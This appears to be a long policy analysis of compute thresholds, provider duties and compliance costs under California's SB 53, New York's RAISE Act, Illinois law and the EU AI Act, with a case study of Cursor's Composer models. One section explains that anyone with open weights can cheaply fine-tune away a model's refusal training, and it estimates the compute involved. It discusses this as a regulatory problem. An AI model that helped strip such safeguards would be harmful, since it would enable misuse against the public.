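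California's attorney general could argue that the second company inherits the first one's compute. The condition refers back to the definition of a frontier model, which counts the original training run. Under that reading, a student who fine-tuned an open-weight model already above 10^26 would also be a frontier developer, and would have to publish a transparency report and watch for critical safety incidents. The legislature wrote in its findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may become dangerous in future, and that further legislation may be needed then. This suggests that it didn't mean SB 53 to reach such developers yet, so a court might well prefer the literal reading.

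The literal reading makes the law easier to avoid. Two companies could divide a training run, with one using 7 × 10^25 operations and the other adding 5 × 10^25, and neither would have used 10^26. California combines affiliated companies' revenue to decide whether a developer is large, but its definition of a frontier developer doesn't combine their compute. No court appears to have ruled on any of this.

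### Two rules that didn't become law

California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning used more than a set amount of compute, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A new state body would have chosen that threshold from 2027. Until then, the version the Legislature passed set it at 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. A company whose fine-tuning exceeded the threshold would have taken on the bill's duties for the new model. Below the threshold, the original developer would have remained responsible for the fine-tuned copy.

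That threshold was close to a third of 10^26, but it was a fixed amount, so a modifier who didn't know the original model's compute would have found it simpler to apply than the European rule. It wouldn't have solved the hard case above, though, because the first company's model was never covered.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, would also have treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Amendments to the Act removed this rule. Without it, a developer could distil a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations into one trained with 5 × 10^24, keep much of the larger model's ability, and have no duties under New York's law unless it had also trained the larger model.

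Europe's rules have a similar gap. A developer that distils somebody else's model doesn't have to count the compute that went into the original. A provider that distils its own systemic-risk model may be worse off, because the Commission could treat the smaller version as part of the same model. The Commission defines a model broadly, partly because techniques such as distillation blur the boundary between one model and the next.

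### Cursor's Composer models

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, released a model called Composer 2. After users spotted references to Kimi, Cursor confirmed that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026)). Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the compute came from the base model and the rest from Cursor's own training. Cursor first trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large amount of code, then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks (Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026)).

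If Robinson's figure is right, Cursor used three times as much compute as the base model's developer, which is nine times the one-third threshold. That ratio would be enough to make Cursor the provider of Composer 2 in the EU, even if the number of operations each company used is unknown.

Whether Composer 2 is a *systemic-risk* model does depend on the number of operations, which can be estimated from published figures. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active on each token. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot made it by training an earlier model, Kimi K2, on about 15 trillion more tokens. This stage took roughly:

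6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP

Kimi K2 itself seems to have taken about as much compute as the other stage of the base model's training. The two stages have equal shares in a chart Cursor published for its next model, as Build Fast with AI describes it. That would put the base model at about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and Composer 2, at four times that, at about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

By this estimate, Moonshot's model is below the European threshold and Cursor's is well above it. Cursor would be presumed to have a systemic-risk model and would take on the full duties, while Moonshot would have only the lighter ones. This seems sensible, because Cursor did most of the training and controls access to the finished product. Moonshot only supplied the model Cursor started from. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through another company's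 hosting platform, under an authorised commercial partnership.

The estimate is rough because reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute to generate attempts at each task, and for models without systemic risk the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the weights. But Cursor would still pass the one-third threshold if just over a ninth of its compute counted, and the total would pass 10^25 if about a quarter did.

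Cursor could also argue that Composer 2 is too specialised to be a general-purpose model. The Commission exempts narrow models, but it counts code as text, and Composer 2 can also answer questions, write plans and search the web. Or Cursor could argue that Composer 2 isn't among the most advanced models, though the company described its results on public coding benchmarks as comparable to those of state-of-the-art systems. Because notices to the Commission are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether Cursor has filed one or made either argument.

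The next version, Composer 2.5, started from the same Kimi checkpoint. The Decoder reported that Cursor says 85% of the compute went to its own additional training, which would put the total at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Both versions are well below the states' threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model.

A later Cursor model will probably cross the threshold. Cursor said in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times as much compute. If that means ten times the total for Composer 2.5, the new model would take about 3.8 × 10^26 operations to train. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), so SpaceX's revenue now counts towards the $500 million test, and crossing the threshold would make Cursor a large frontier developer. Because the companies are training this model from scratch,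 they can't avoid the threshold by arguing that some of the compute was someone else's.

### Removing safeguards with almost no compute

The one-third rule works well for Cursor because its training used a lot of compute, but some of the most dangerous modifications need very little. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and anyone who has the weights can undo much of this training by fine-tuning the model on examples in which it complies. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 million tokens of examples, this would take 6 × 10^18 FLOP, or about three and a half hours on one H100 chip. If the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the fine-tuning would use less than a millionth of the compute that would make the modifier a provider.

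The AI Office could call this a significant change in systemic risk and treat the modifier as a provider anyway. But the Commission's explanation of the rule suggests making the original provider responsible. The Commission holds heavy modifiers responsible because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how their changes will affect the risk. A provider that publishes its weights can easily foresee that somebody will try to remove the model's refusals, so it should have to assess the model on the assumption that they will succeed.

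Open-weight developers can fairly object to this because they can't supervise the people who download a model, so they would be answering for the acts of strangers. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides duties among developers, fine-tuners and others partly by control and foreseeability. In this case, the original developer can foresee that someone may strip the safeguards, but the person who strips them has control.

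The developer still decides whether to publish the model's weights. Before publishing, it can fine-tune its own copy to remove the safeguards, then test whether that copy could give serious help with a weapon. If it could, the developer can keep the weights private. Otherwise, it matters much less that strangers can remove the safeguards too. The fine-tuning costs little, but the tests may be expensive.

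Testing before release becomes a weaker safeguard over time, because a developer can test only against the methods known at release, while the weights stay available as those methods improve. Two years later, someone might use better fine-tuning or better tools to get much more out of the model. It would be unreasonable to blame the developer for failing to predict this, but no one could withdraw the model.

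Putting the full duties on everyone who fine-tunes a model wouldn't help much. A criminal who removes a model's safeguards to build a weapon won't file a risk assessment with the AI Office. Most of those who complied would be hospitals, universities and small companies whose changes had nothing to do with weapons, and regulators would have to search through their filings for the few that mattered.

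The case for a duty is stronger for people who openly publish versions of a powerful model with the safeguards removed. They know what they have changed, and regulators can often find them. Removing safeguards takes negligible compute, so a rule for them would have to depend on the kind of change. SB 1047 had a suitable definition of "post-training modification", which included "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse" by whatever means, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

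The Commission could also measure how much a model's behaviour has changed. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, develops one way to do this. Such a test could catch a tiny fine-tune that made a model answer dangerous questions, and could spare a company that used a lot of compute to improve a model's Portuguese.

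The drawback is that modifiers would have to test their models to find out whether they had any duties. Calculating a compute fraction takes a few minutes, while a good behavioural test may take expertise that a small company doesn't have. Regulators could limit this burden by applying the compute rule to most modifiers and requiring behavioural tests only from those who distribute modified versions of systemic-risk models. The state laws have neither kind of rule. Someone in California who strips the safeguards from an open-weight frontier model and publishes the result probably has no duties under SB 53, because they have used far fewer than 10^26 operations.

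## What does compliance cost?

Few estimates exist of what the four laws cost developers, and the most useful ones are for drafts that legislators later changed. By these estimates, extra testing and documentation cost roughly $1 million to $1.5 million per model, and paperwork alone takes a company one or two thousand hours in the first year. The figures are based on assumptions about staff time, not on any company's accounts.

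The main source for Europe is *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit that published it during negotiations over the AI Act and used it to argue for stricter rules. For the United States, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked language models to estimate compliance hours. Rinehart's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) explains the method, and *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) applies it to the RAISE Act, which Rinehart opposed. There are also two official estimates. One accompanied a proposed federal reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). The other, in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), covers only the state's own costs.

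| Source | Date | What it prices | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Future Society | December 2023 | European Parliament's draft of the AI Act | Assumed staff time and salaries, informed by interviews | 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment in a model |
| Federal Register | September 2024 | Proposed federal reports on models above 10^26 operations and large computing clusters | Agency estimate | 5,000 hours a year for all companies together |
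| Rinehart | March 2025 | The same federal rule | Language models | 280 to 1,140 hours per company in the first year |
| Rinehart | June 2025 | RAISE Act before its amendment | Language models | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, then 280 to 1,600 a year |
| California Legislature | September 2025 | SB 53, costs to the state only | Fiscal analysis by a legislative committee | Low millions of dollars a year for the main agency |

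### Which costs does the law cause?

The cost of complying with a law is only the spending that a company would not have done anyway. If a company already spends $5 million a year on testing and safety documents, and a new law raises that to $6 million, the law costs it $1 million. A rival that did nothing before must spend the full $6 million, so the law adds the most cost for the least careful developer.

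By this measure, SB 53 should cost the leading developers little. In a letter quoted by the California Legislature, Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Anthropic supported the bill and had a reason to make compliance sound cheap, but it and OpenAI were publishing long safety documents before the law required them. Other developers may have more to do, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that companies' safety frameworks vary substantially in scope and thresholds.

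Anthropic's letter also gives a reason to count some of the old spending. The company warned that without the law, developers could face growing pressure to cut back their safety programmes to compete. If a company would have abandoned its tests in 2027 and the law stops it, then from that point the tests count as a cost of the law and any harm they prevent counts as a benefit.

The new costs are probably higher in Europe. CSET says the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice goes "far beyond current industry practices". CSET also expects signatories to have less administrative work than providers that prove their compliance some other way, so refusing to sign may not save money.

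The state would also incur costs. The California Legislature expected the Office of Emergency Services to need perhaps the low millions of dollars a year to handle risk summaries and incident reports. It estimated that the Department of Technology's annual review of definitions would cost possibly hundreds of thousands of dollars, and new enforcement staff at the Department of Justice a similar amount or more. Planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster unrelated to developers' duties, would cost another $2.5 million.

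California's taxpayers cover the cost of running its programme, including the time officials spend reading developers' reports, whereas New York and Illinois charge large developers for running theirs. A comparison of total costs across the states therefore has to include both public spending and the charges to developers.

### The estimate for Europe

The Future Society tried to count only new costs, so it left out the safety testing that companies were already doing. For extra internal testing, it assumed that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would need five more people for three months, at San Francisco salaries of €200,000 to about €425,000 a year. It lengthened this period by a third for every tenfold increase in compute.

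For outside evaluation, it assumed experts charging $3,000 a day for ten days a month, company staff to help them, and €30,000 in flat fees. It also assumed that half of all models at 10^25 FLOP would fail the first time and need a second evaluation, rising to 90% at 10^26. Documentation and a quality management system (internal procedures for making sure staff follow the rules) came to €360,000 for a model of any size. Those assumptions give the following costs per model:

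| | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | €483,000 | €644,000 |
| External evaluations | €138,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €981,000 | €1,414,000 |
| Share of the investment in the model | 0.42% | 0.07% |

Ten times as much compute raises the cost of compliance by only 44%, which is why its share of the investment falls so steeply.

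These shares look small partly because The Future Society divided compliance costs by a total investment that includes buying all the chips needed for training. For OpenAI's GPT-4, that total is €457 million. But a company can use the same chips to train its next model or serve customers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), drawing on Epoch AI's data, puts the GPT-4 training run alone at $41 million. The compliance cost for GPT-4, about $1.1 million, is 0.22% of the total investment and 2.7% of the cost of the training run. The higher share is still modest, but it is 12 times the published one. The Future Society defends including the chips because leading developers do buy their own, and because it considers raising the capital the real obstacle.

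The final rules make it doubtful that The Future Society's estimate is an upper bound. The Future Society called it one because it had priced the strictest draft then under negotiation, but it left out security, incident response and supervisory fees, and the Code of Practice has stricter requirements for outside evaluation than the estimate assumed. The Code covers at least four risks and gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. At $3,000 a day, one expert working 20 days on each of the four risks would cost $240,000. A team of five on each would cost $1.2 million, more than The Future Society's total for a model at 10^25 FLOP.

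### Asking language models to count the hours

Rinehart prompted ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate how many hours a company would spend complying with a rule. The most striking result was for risk assessments under California's consumer privacy law. Economists working for the state had estimated 120 hours in the first year. Estimates from Claude and Grok ranged from 400 to 580 hours, and those from ChatGPT ranged from 90 to 250.

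The figure of 400 to 580 hours can't be used to estimate the cost of a frontier AI law, because it is for a privacy rule about how ordinary businesses use personal information. Complying with that rule doesn't involve finding out whether a model could help build a biological weapon. Rinehart's totals of billions of dollars don't apply either, because they come from multiplying the hours by as many as 52,326 businesses, and only a handful of developers have trained a model above 10^26 operations.

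For a second privacy rule, on automated decisions, Claude's and Grok's estimates were only 1.25 to 2 times the state's upper figure, and ChatGPT's were below it. Official estimates are therefore not necessarily three to five times too low. Nobody checked any of the estimates against a company's recorded hours, so similar estimates from two models may reflect the same mistake.

The privacy estimates still suggest that officials may underestimate recurring work. The state's economists expected the assessments to take only 18 to 36 hours in each year after the first, while all three models produced higher estimates. Frontier developers also have recurring work, since they must review their frameworks every year and write a new report for each model. But official estimates can be wrong in either direction. Rinehart cites a federal audit of 200 paperwork estimates that found one too low by as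 much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

The proposed federal rule, based on President Biden's since-rescinded executive order, was closer to the present laws because it applied at 10^26 operations. It would have required companies to notify the Commerce Department every quarter about large training runs and computing clusters, then answer its questions about security and test results. The department estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year in total for "between zero and 15 companies". Rinehart divided the hours by 15 to get 333 per company and compared this with estimates of 280 from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude. With five companies, the department's total would have come to 1,000 hours each, so the apparent gap between its estimate and Claude's depends largely on how many companies share the total.

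Trade groups told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. Rinehart quotes only one figure in dollars, $570,000 to $815,500 a year, which came from the head of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency.

Of Rinehart's estimates, only the one for the RAISE Act covers one of the four laws. Its first-year range is 1,070 to 2,810 hours, which is between half and one and a half times the annual hours of a full-time job. At $56.40 an hour, the blended wage that California's economists used, the low end would cost about $60,000. At $250 an hour, the highest rate from any model in Rinehart's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (2025), the high end would cost about $700,000.

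*New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, a Claude transcript that is apparently one of the sources for Rinehart's range, contains an addition error. It gives totals of 2,100 to 2,800 hours for the first year and 1,200 to 1,600 for each later year, but the hours it lists for individual tasks add up to only 1,900 to 2,600 for the first year and 800 to 1,115 for each later year. The top of Rinehart's range for later years may therefore be nearly 500 hours too high.

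The transcript's estimate is also based on an earlier version of New York's bill. It includes 300 to 400 hours in the first year for annual outside audits, a requirement New York later dropped. Those hours are now more useful as a rough guess for Illinois, whose audit clause is similar. They cover only the company's own work, such as choosing the auditor, gathering records and redacting the report, not the auditor's fee.

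### What the money buys

Companies pay some costs once and others for every model. A company can use the same framework for ten models, but it has to test each one.

| Item | How it grows | Available price |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and policy staff, documentation | Mostly fixed | €360,000 (The Future Society), or $60,000 to $700,000 from Rinehart's first-year hours |
| Internal evaluations | With each new model | €483,000 to €644,000 per model |
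| External evaluations | With each new model | €138,000 to €410,000 per model |
| Compliance audit | Mostly fixed | 200 to 400 hours of the company's time a year, plus an unpriced fee |
| Security | Mostly fixed, but rises with the level of protection | About $1 million a year for five staff at $200,000 each |
| Incident response | Mostly fixed, plus work on each incident | 100 to 150 hours to set up, then 50 to 80 a year |
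| Supervisory fees | Fixed for each company | Depends on the regulator's budget |

The hours for audits and incident response come from the Claude transcript and are the weakest figures in the table. The security figure is only an illustration. Five people are enough to keep one on duty at all times, but a company that wants to stop state-backed hackers may have to rebuild its data centres, and a salary estimate doesn't include that cost.

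Audit fees are hard to estimate because there is hardly a market yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that no standardised external audits exist. The fee will also depend on how deeply the auditor looks. Illinois requires a check that the company followed the law and its own framework. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a more demanding audit, in which outsiders would use non-public information to assess the company's systems and verify its safety claims. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to outside compliance reviews, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), so part of the fee won't be a new cost for them.

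*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the statute behind New York's supervisory fee, doesn't specify the amount. California's estimate for its own agency suggests that a supervisory programme could cost a few million dollars a year, or several hundred thousand for each of six companies.

### The same bill for three companies

This illustrative calculation assumes that each company trains one 10^26 FLOP model a year and pays for everything in the table above. The Future Society's figures for that model come to about $1.5 million, and five security staff cost $1 million. Another $0.5 million, which is a guess, covers the audit, incident response and fees. The total is $3 million a year.

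The training budgets are also assumptions. The smallest company spends more on training than it earns, which a start-up can do while investors fund it.

| Annual revenue | Annual training spending | Compliance cost | Share of revenue | Share of training spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $100 million | $3 million | 6% | 3% |
| $500 million | $300 million | $3 million | 0.6% | 1% |
| $20 billion | $5 billion | $3 million | 0.015% | 0.06% |

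Compliance takes up 400 times as large a share of revenue at the smallest company as at the largest, and 50 times as large a share of training spending. The revenue comparison exaggerates the difference because a start-up pays many of its bills with investors' money. But investors expect that money to produce a better model, so a compliance cost equal to 3% of training spending is still noticeable.

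A large company usually releases more than one model. If the biggest company in the table released ten a year and tested each separately, its bill would rise to about $13 million, still less than 0.1% of its revenue.

The estimates could easily be several times too low. If the true cost were $30 million a year, the largest company would pay 0.15% of its $20 billion revenue, and the smallest would pay 60% of its $50 million, which could put it out of business. The weakness of the evidence therefore matters a great deal for the smallest company but hardly matters for the largest, whose direct cost would be small under any plausible error. However, this calculation applies the same duties to all three companies, while the state laws excuse smaller developers from most of them.

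### One set of documents for four laws

A company covered by all four laws can reuse some of its compliance work. New York's rule on safety frameworks uses the same language as California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the Illinois law takes the same approach. One framework and one transparency report per AI model should therefore satisfy all three states, and the company can send each regulator the same summary of risks from internal use.

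New York's legislators brought their bill closer to California's law by rewriting it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts that when Governor Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, she objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The two states' laws could diverge again, because the amended act gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules.

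The EU's Code of Practice overlaps with the state laws but requires more. A company could write its framework to the European standard, check that it covers California's ten subjects, and publish a redacted version in the United States. The company would need to do the underlying testing only once.

A company may still have a legal reason to write two frameworks. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so California's attorney general can enforce any European commitment the developer copies into its American framework. A cautious lawyer might recommend a detailed version for the AI Office and a vaguer one for California. The added cost of drafting two versions and keeping them consistent would then be partly the company's own choice, made to reduce its legal risk.

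Registration, supervisory fees and incident reports are harder to share across regimes, because each regime that requires them sets its own forms, charges or deadlines. No other regime's paperwork can replace the Illinois audit. The filings are short, and incident reports should be rare under the states' narrow definitions. Keeping track of four sets of rules as they change is probably the more lasting expense. At the Claude transcript's figure of 400 to 600 hours per safety framework, writing four separately would take 1,600 to 2,400 hours. Writing one and adapting it for the other three regimes would take 640 to 960 hours, if each adaptation took a fifth as long as the original.

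Trade groups have complained more about reporting frequency and penalties than about duplication. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations called quarterly summaries of internal risks unnecessary in a joint letter on SB 53, quoted by the California Legislature. They also objected to a fine of up to $1 million for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations.

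### When compliance delays a release

A delay could cost a large developer far more than the paperwork. If a company with $20 billion in revenue expects a new model to raise its sales by 10%, each four-week delay postpones about $150 million in revenue, which is 50 times the annual compliance bill in the illustration.

None of the state laws sets a waiting period. A developer in California can publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model. The EU's Code is more likely to cause delay, because a signatory must finish its evaluations and judge the risks acceptable before release. But the developer can run many of the tests while engineers prepare the product. Only days added to the schedule count as delay, so four weeks of testing that a company would have done anyway don't count.

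A developer also loses less business from a delay when its competitors are delayed too. Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* describes a company that tests for six months, loses market share to one that tests for three, and then cuts its own testing to keep up. If both had to test for six months, neither would lose customers to the other. The state laws let each developer choose its own testing period, so they don't equalize the delay.

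Some of the delays in releasing models in 2026 had causes other than compute thresholds. Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU for large general-purpose AI models* suggests that more developers may have to follow Anthropic's restricted launch of Mythos and hold back general access until they have evaluated a model properly. But Anthropic made that decision before the AI Office could enforce the Act, so the lost sales should not count as a cost of European law. US export controls then kept Anthropic's models off the market for over two weeks, which was not a cost of any compute threshold either. Tucker's *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026) reports that many details of the US government's new process for advanced models remain confidential, so companies will find it hard to budget for more federal delays.

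### How much harm would the laws have to prevent?

Neither The Future Society nor Rinehart puts a dollar value on the harm these rules might prevent. The Future Society mentions a better reputation and easier access to business customers as benefits to the developer, but doesn't price them. Rinehart acknowledges that the costs might be justified.

Whether the laws are worth their cost depends on how much they reduce the chance of a disaster. If six large developers each spent $3 million a year and California spent another $2 million, the total would be $20 million. SB 53 counts damage of more than $1 billion from one incident as catastrophic. The laws would pay for themselves if they lowered the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by two percentage points, or of a $100 billion disaster by 0.02 points. Someone who thinks such disasters are possible, and that the duties do anything at all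 to prevent them, will probably consider $20 million a year cheap.

If each of the six companies also had to delay a release by four weeks, at $150 million each, the total cost would be $920 million. To offset that, the laws would have to prevent nearly one $1 billion disaster every year, or lower the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by almost one percentage point. This overstates the loss, since postponed revenue isn't all profit and some customers would buy later or from someone else. But it suggests that opponents of these laws would have a stronger case if they could show that the duties delay releases than if they counted hours of paperwork.

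## Do smaller developers carry a heavier load?

In California, New York and Illinois, a frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less has only a few light duties, and the expensive ones apply only to larger companies. In the EU, every provider of a systemic-risk model has the full set of duties whatever its size, so a small provider has to spend a larger share of its resources on them. The EU offers smaller firms some relief, but mostly on paperwork.

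### What the states require of a small frontier developer

Most AI start-ups have no duties under the state laws. As Davis Wright Tremaine points out, companies that only use, host, license or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York. The definitions in California and Illinois lead to the same result. For those that do train a model above 10^26 operations, the duties divide as follows:

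| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Nothing | Write, publish and follow one, and review it every year |
| New models | Publish seven basic facts | Add summaries of risk assessments and outside evaluation |
| Internal use of models | Nothing | Send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risk |
| Incidents | Report critical safety incidents | Nothing more |
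| Public statements | Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Make none about following the framework |
| Whistleblowers (California) | Don't silence or punish staff who report dangers | Run an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates |
| Registration and fees | Nothing | File and pay in New York and Illinois |
| Compliance audit | Nothing | Hire an auditor every year in Illinois, from 2028 |

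Illinois has whistleblower protections like California's, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, has no section on whistleblowers. Illinois also requires large developers to make their risk summaries machine-readable, according to Morrison Foerster.

SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a small developer's main legal risk under that law is probably a lawsuit from its staff over retaliation.

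The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines frontier developers to include companies that have only started training a frontier model. A start-up that plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations therefore counts as a frontier developer once training starts, even if it runs out of money a tenth of the way through. But it owes no transparency report, because it has no frontier model to release.

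### How revenue became the dividing line

In early July 2025, SB 53 had no revenue test. Anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations was a "large developer" and had to meet every requirement in the bill. The justification, given in one of the bill's findings, was that the threshold captured only developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

At a hearing on 16 July, Senator Wiener agreed to add a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. According to the California Legislature's committee analysis, the figure came from Anthropic, which had used it nine days earlier in its proposal for a transparency law. The amendments also appear to have deleted the finding about hundreds of millions of dollars, which is missing from the final act.

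Legislators raised the threshold to $500 million in September as one of several concessions to opponents. The California Legislature's later analysis does not identify who wanted the higher figure.

The September version added duties for some companies and reduced them for others. Under the July amendments, a company with less than $100 million in revenue had no duties, but the final law gives it the basic ones. Companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million gained the most, because they went from the full set of duties to the basic set.

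Three of the bill's critics, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA, objected to the revenue test itself. Their joint letter said SB 53 should focus on "model risk, not developer size", and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small companies can build powerful models. Many of the groups' members are large companies that would benefit if their smaller rivals had the same duties, but the governor's working group had already made the same argument. It called thresholds based on the developer "generally undesirable" because they can miss important small developers and catch big companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

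The working group had also criticised relying on compute alone, and the July analysis cites that criticism as the reason legislators added a revenue test. But the group had also advised against that type of threshold.

Anthropic defended the exemption in its letter supporting the bill, writing that smaller companies are "less likely to develop powerful models" and should not bear unnecessary burdens. This is a weak argument for the revenue cutoff, because the cutoff only affects companies that have already trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations.

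The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 defined large developers by their spending instead of their revenue. It covered developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models, according to Gluck. The 2026 amendment replaced this test with California's revenue test, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

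Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says that the change narrows the class of large developers. Gluck, comparing the two tests before the amendment, wrote more cautiously that a revenue test could cover a different group of companies. Three invented companies, each with one model just above or well above 10^26 operations, show why Gluck's description is better:

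| Company | California, July 2025 ($100 million in revenue) | New York's original act ($100 million spent on compute) | California and New York now ($500 million in revenue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million in revenue, $340 million spent on compute | No duties | All duties | Basic duties |
| $200 million in revenue, $90 million spent on compute | All duties | No duties | Basic duties |
| $5 billion in revenue, $80 million spent on compute | All duties | No duties | All duties |

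New York's change released the first company, a laboratory living on investors' money, from most duties. It also brought the third, a rich company that has trained one fairly cheap model, under the law.

### Europe's relief for small firms

One of the AI Act's explanatory notes calls for simplified ways for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) to comply without excessive cost. But Article 55, which contains the heavier duties, has no exemption for SMEs.

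The Code of Practice implements some of that relief. SMEs that sign it can send the AI Office less detailed reports and ask the office for help with the requirement to use outside evaluators. Documentation and quality management make up just over a third of The Future Society's cost estimate for a model at 10^25 FLOP. If the relief halved those costs, which is a generous assumption, the total would fall by 18%.

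The Act's fines are harsher on small providers of general-purpose models than on other small companies. If an SME breaks the rules on high-risk AI systems, for example, the maximum fine is a percentage of its turnover or a fixed sum, whichever is *lower*. For providers of general-purpose models, the maximum is whichever is *higher*, so even a very small provider could in theory be fined €15 million, although the Commission has to take proportionality into account.

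The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 law amending the AI Act, does not seem to have changed much for these providers. In its November 2025 proposal for the law, the Commission sought to extend several SME privileges to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Those privileges, such as simpler technical documentation and lower maximum fines, mainly concerned high-risk AI systems. The proposal did not change the duties in Article 55, and the Code already gave small mid-caps the same relief as SMEs.

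Europe's definition of an SME can also include a very rich laboratory. A company qualifies if it has fewer than 250 employees and *either* a turnover of up to €50 million *or* a balance sheet of up to €43 million. A laboratory with 60 employees, no sales and €2 billion in cash qualifies, unless larger companies own too much of it.

### Firms near the lines

Developers rarely disclose training compute, so most of the figures below are estimates. The models date from 2024 to 2026, and newer ones from the same companies may have used more compute.

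| Developer and model | Training compute (FLOP) | Disclosed or estimated | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok-3 (2025) | More than 10^26 | Estimated by Epoch AI | Above both lines |
| Cursor, Composer 2.5 (2026) | About 3.8 × 10^25 | Estimated, partly from Cursor's figures | Above the EU line only |
| Mistral, Large 2 (2024) | About 2 × 10^25 | Estimated | Above the EU line only |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.5 (2026) | About 5.8 × 10^24 | Estimated, partly from disclosed figures | Below both |
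| Alibaba, Qwen3-235B (2025) | About 4.8 × 10^24 | Estimated from disclosed parameters and tokens | Below both |
| DeepSeek, V3 (2024) | About 3.3 × 10^24 | Estimated from disclosed parameters and tokens | Below both |
| Safe Superintelligence | Unknown | Not disclosed | Unknown |

DeepSeek is a poor example for the trade groups' argument. The company disclosed that V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about a thirtieth of the state threshold, and R1 added only a little training to that. SB 53 would not have covered either model even without a revenue test. The other two Chinese open-weight models in the table are also below the European threshold, so their developers have only the lighter EU duties.

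Mistral, a French company, probably gains nothing from either kind of relief. Training its Large 2 model took about twice the compute of the EU threshold, and its annual revenue had reportedly passed $400 million by early 2026, which is too high to qualify as an SME or a small mid-cap. In the United States, it would have only the basic duties if it crossed 10^26 operations while its previous year's revenue was still below $500 million.

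xAI shows how much the rule on affiliates matters. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Grok-3 was the first model in its data to pass 10^26 operations. xAI was then a young company with modest sales, but Elon Musk controlled both it and SpaceX, which had billions of dollars in revenue. SB 53 was not yet in force. If it had been, SpaceX's revenue would have made xAI a large frontier developer, because the law counts companies under common control.

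Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without selling a product. Thinking Machines Lab raised about $2 billion in 2025 before releasing its first product. Neither is known to have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, but both could afford to.

As of May 2026, OpenAI and xAI, neither of which is small, had trained all of the models known to exceed 10^26 operations. The states' category of frontier developers with lighter duties may therefore have been empty, or it may have contained laboratories that had not disclosed how much compute they were using.

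### Do the laws burden start-ups?

The price of training is the best evidence that the state laws don't burden smaller developers more heavily. A company that can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations can also afford to document seven facts about its model. An H100 chip running at half its peak speed would need about 56 million hours to perform that many operations. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $110 million, not counting staff, data and failed experiments.

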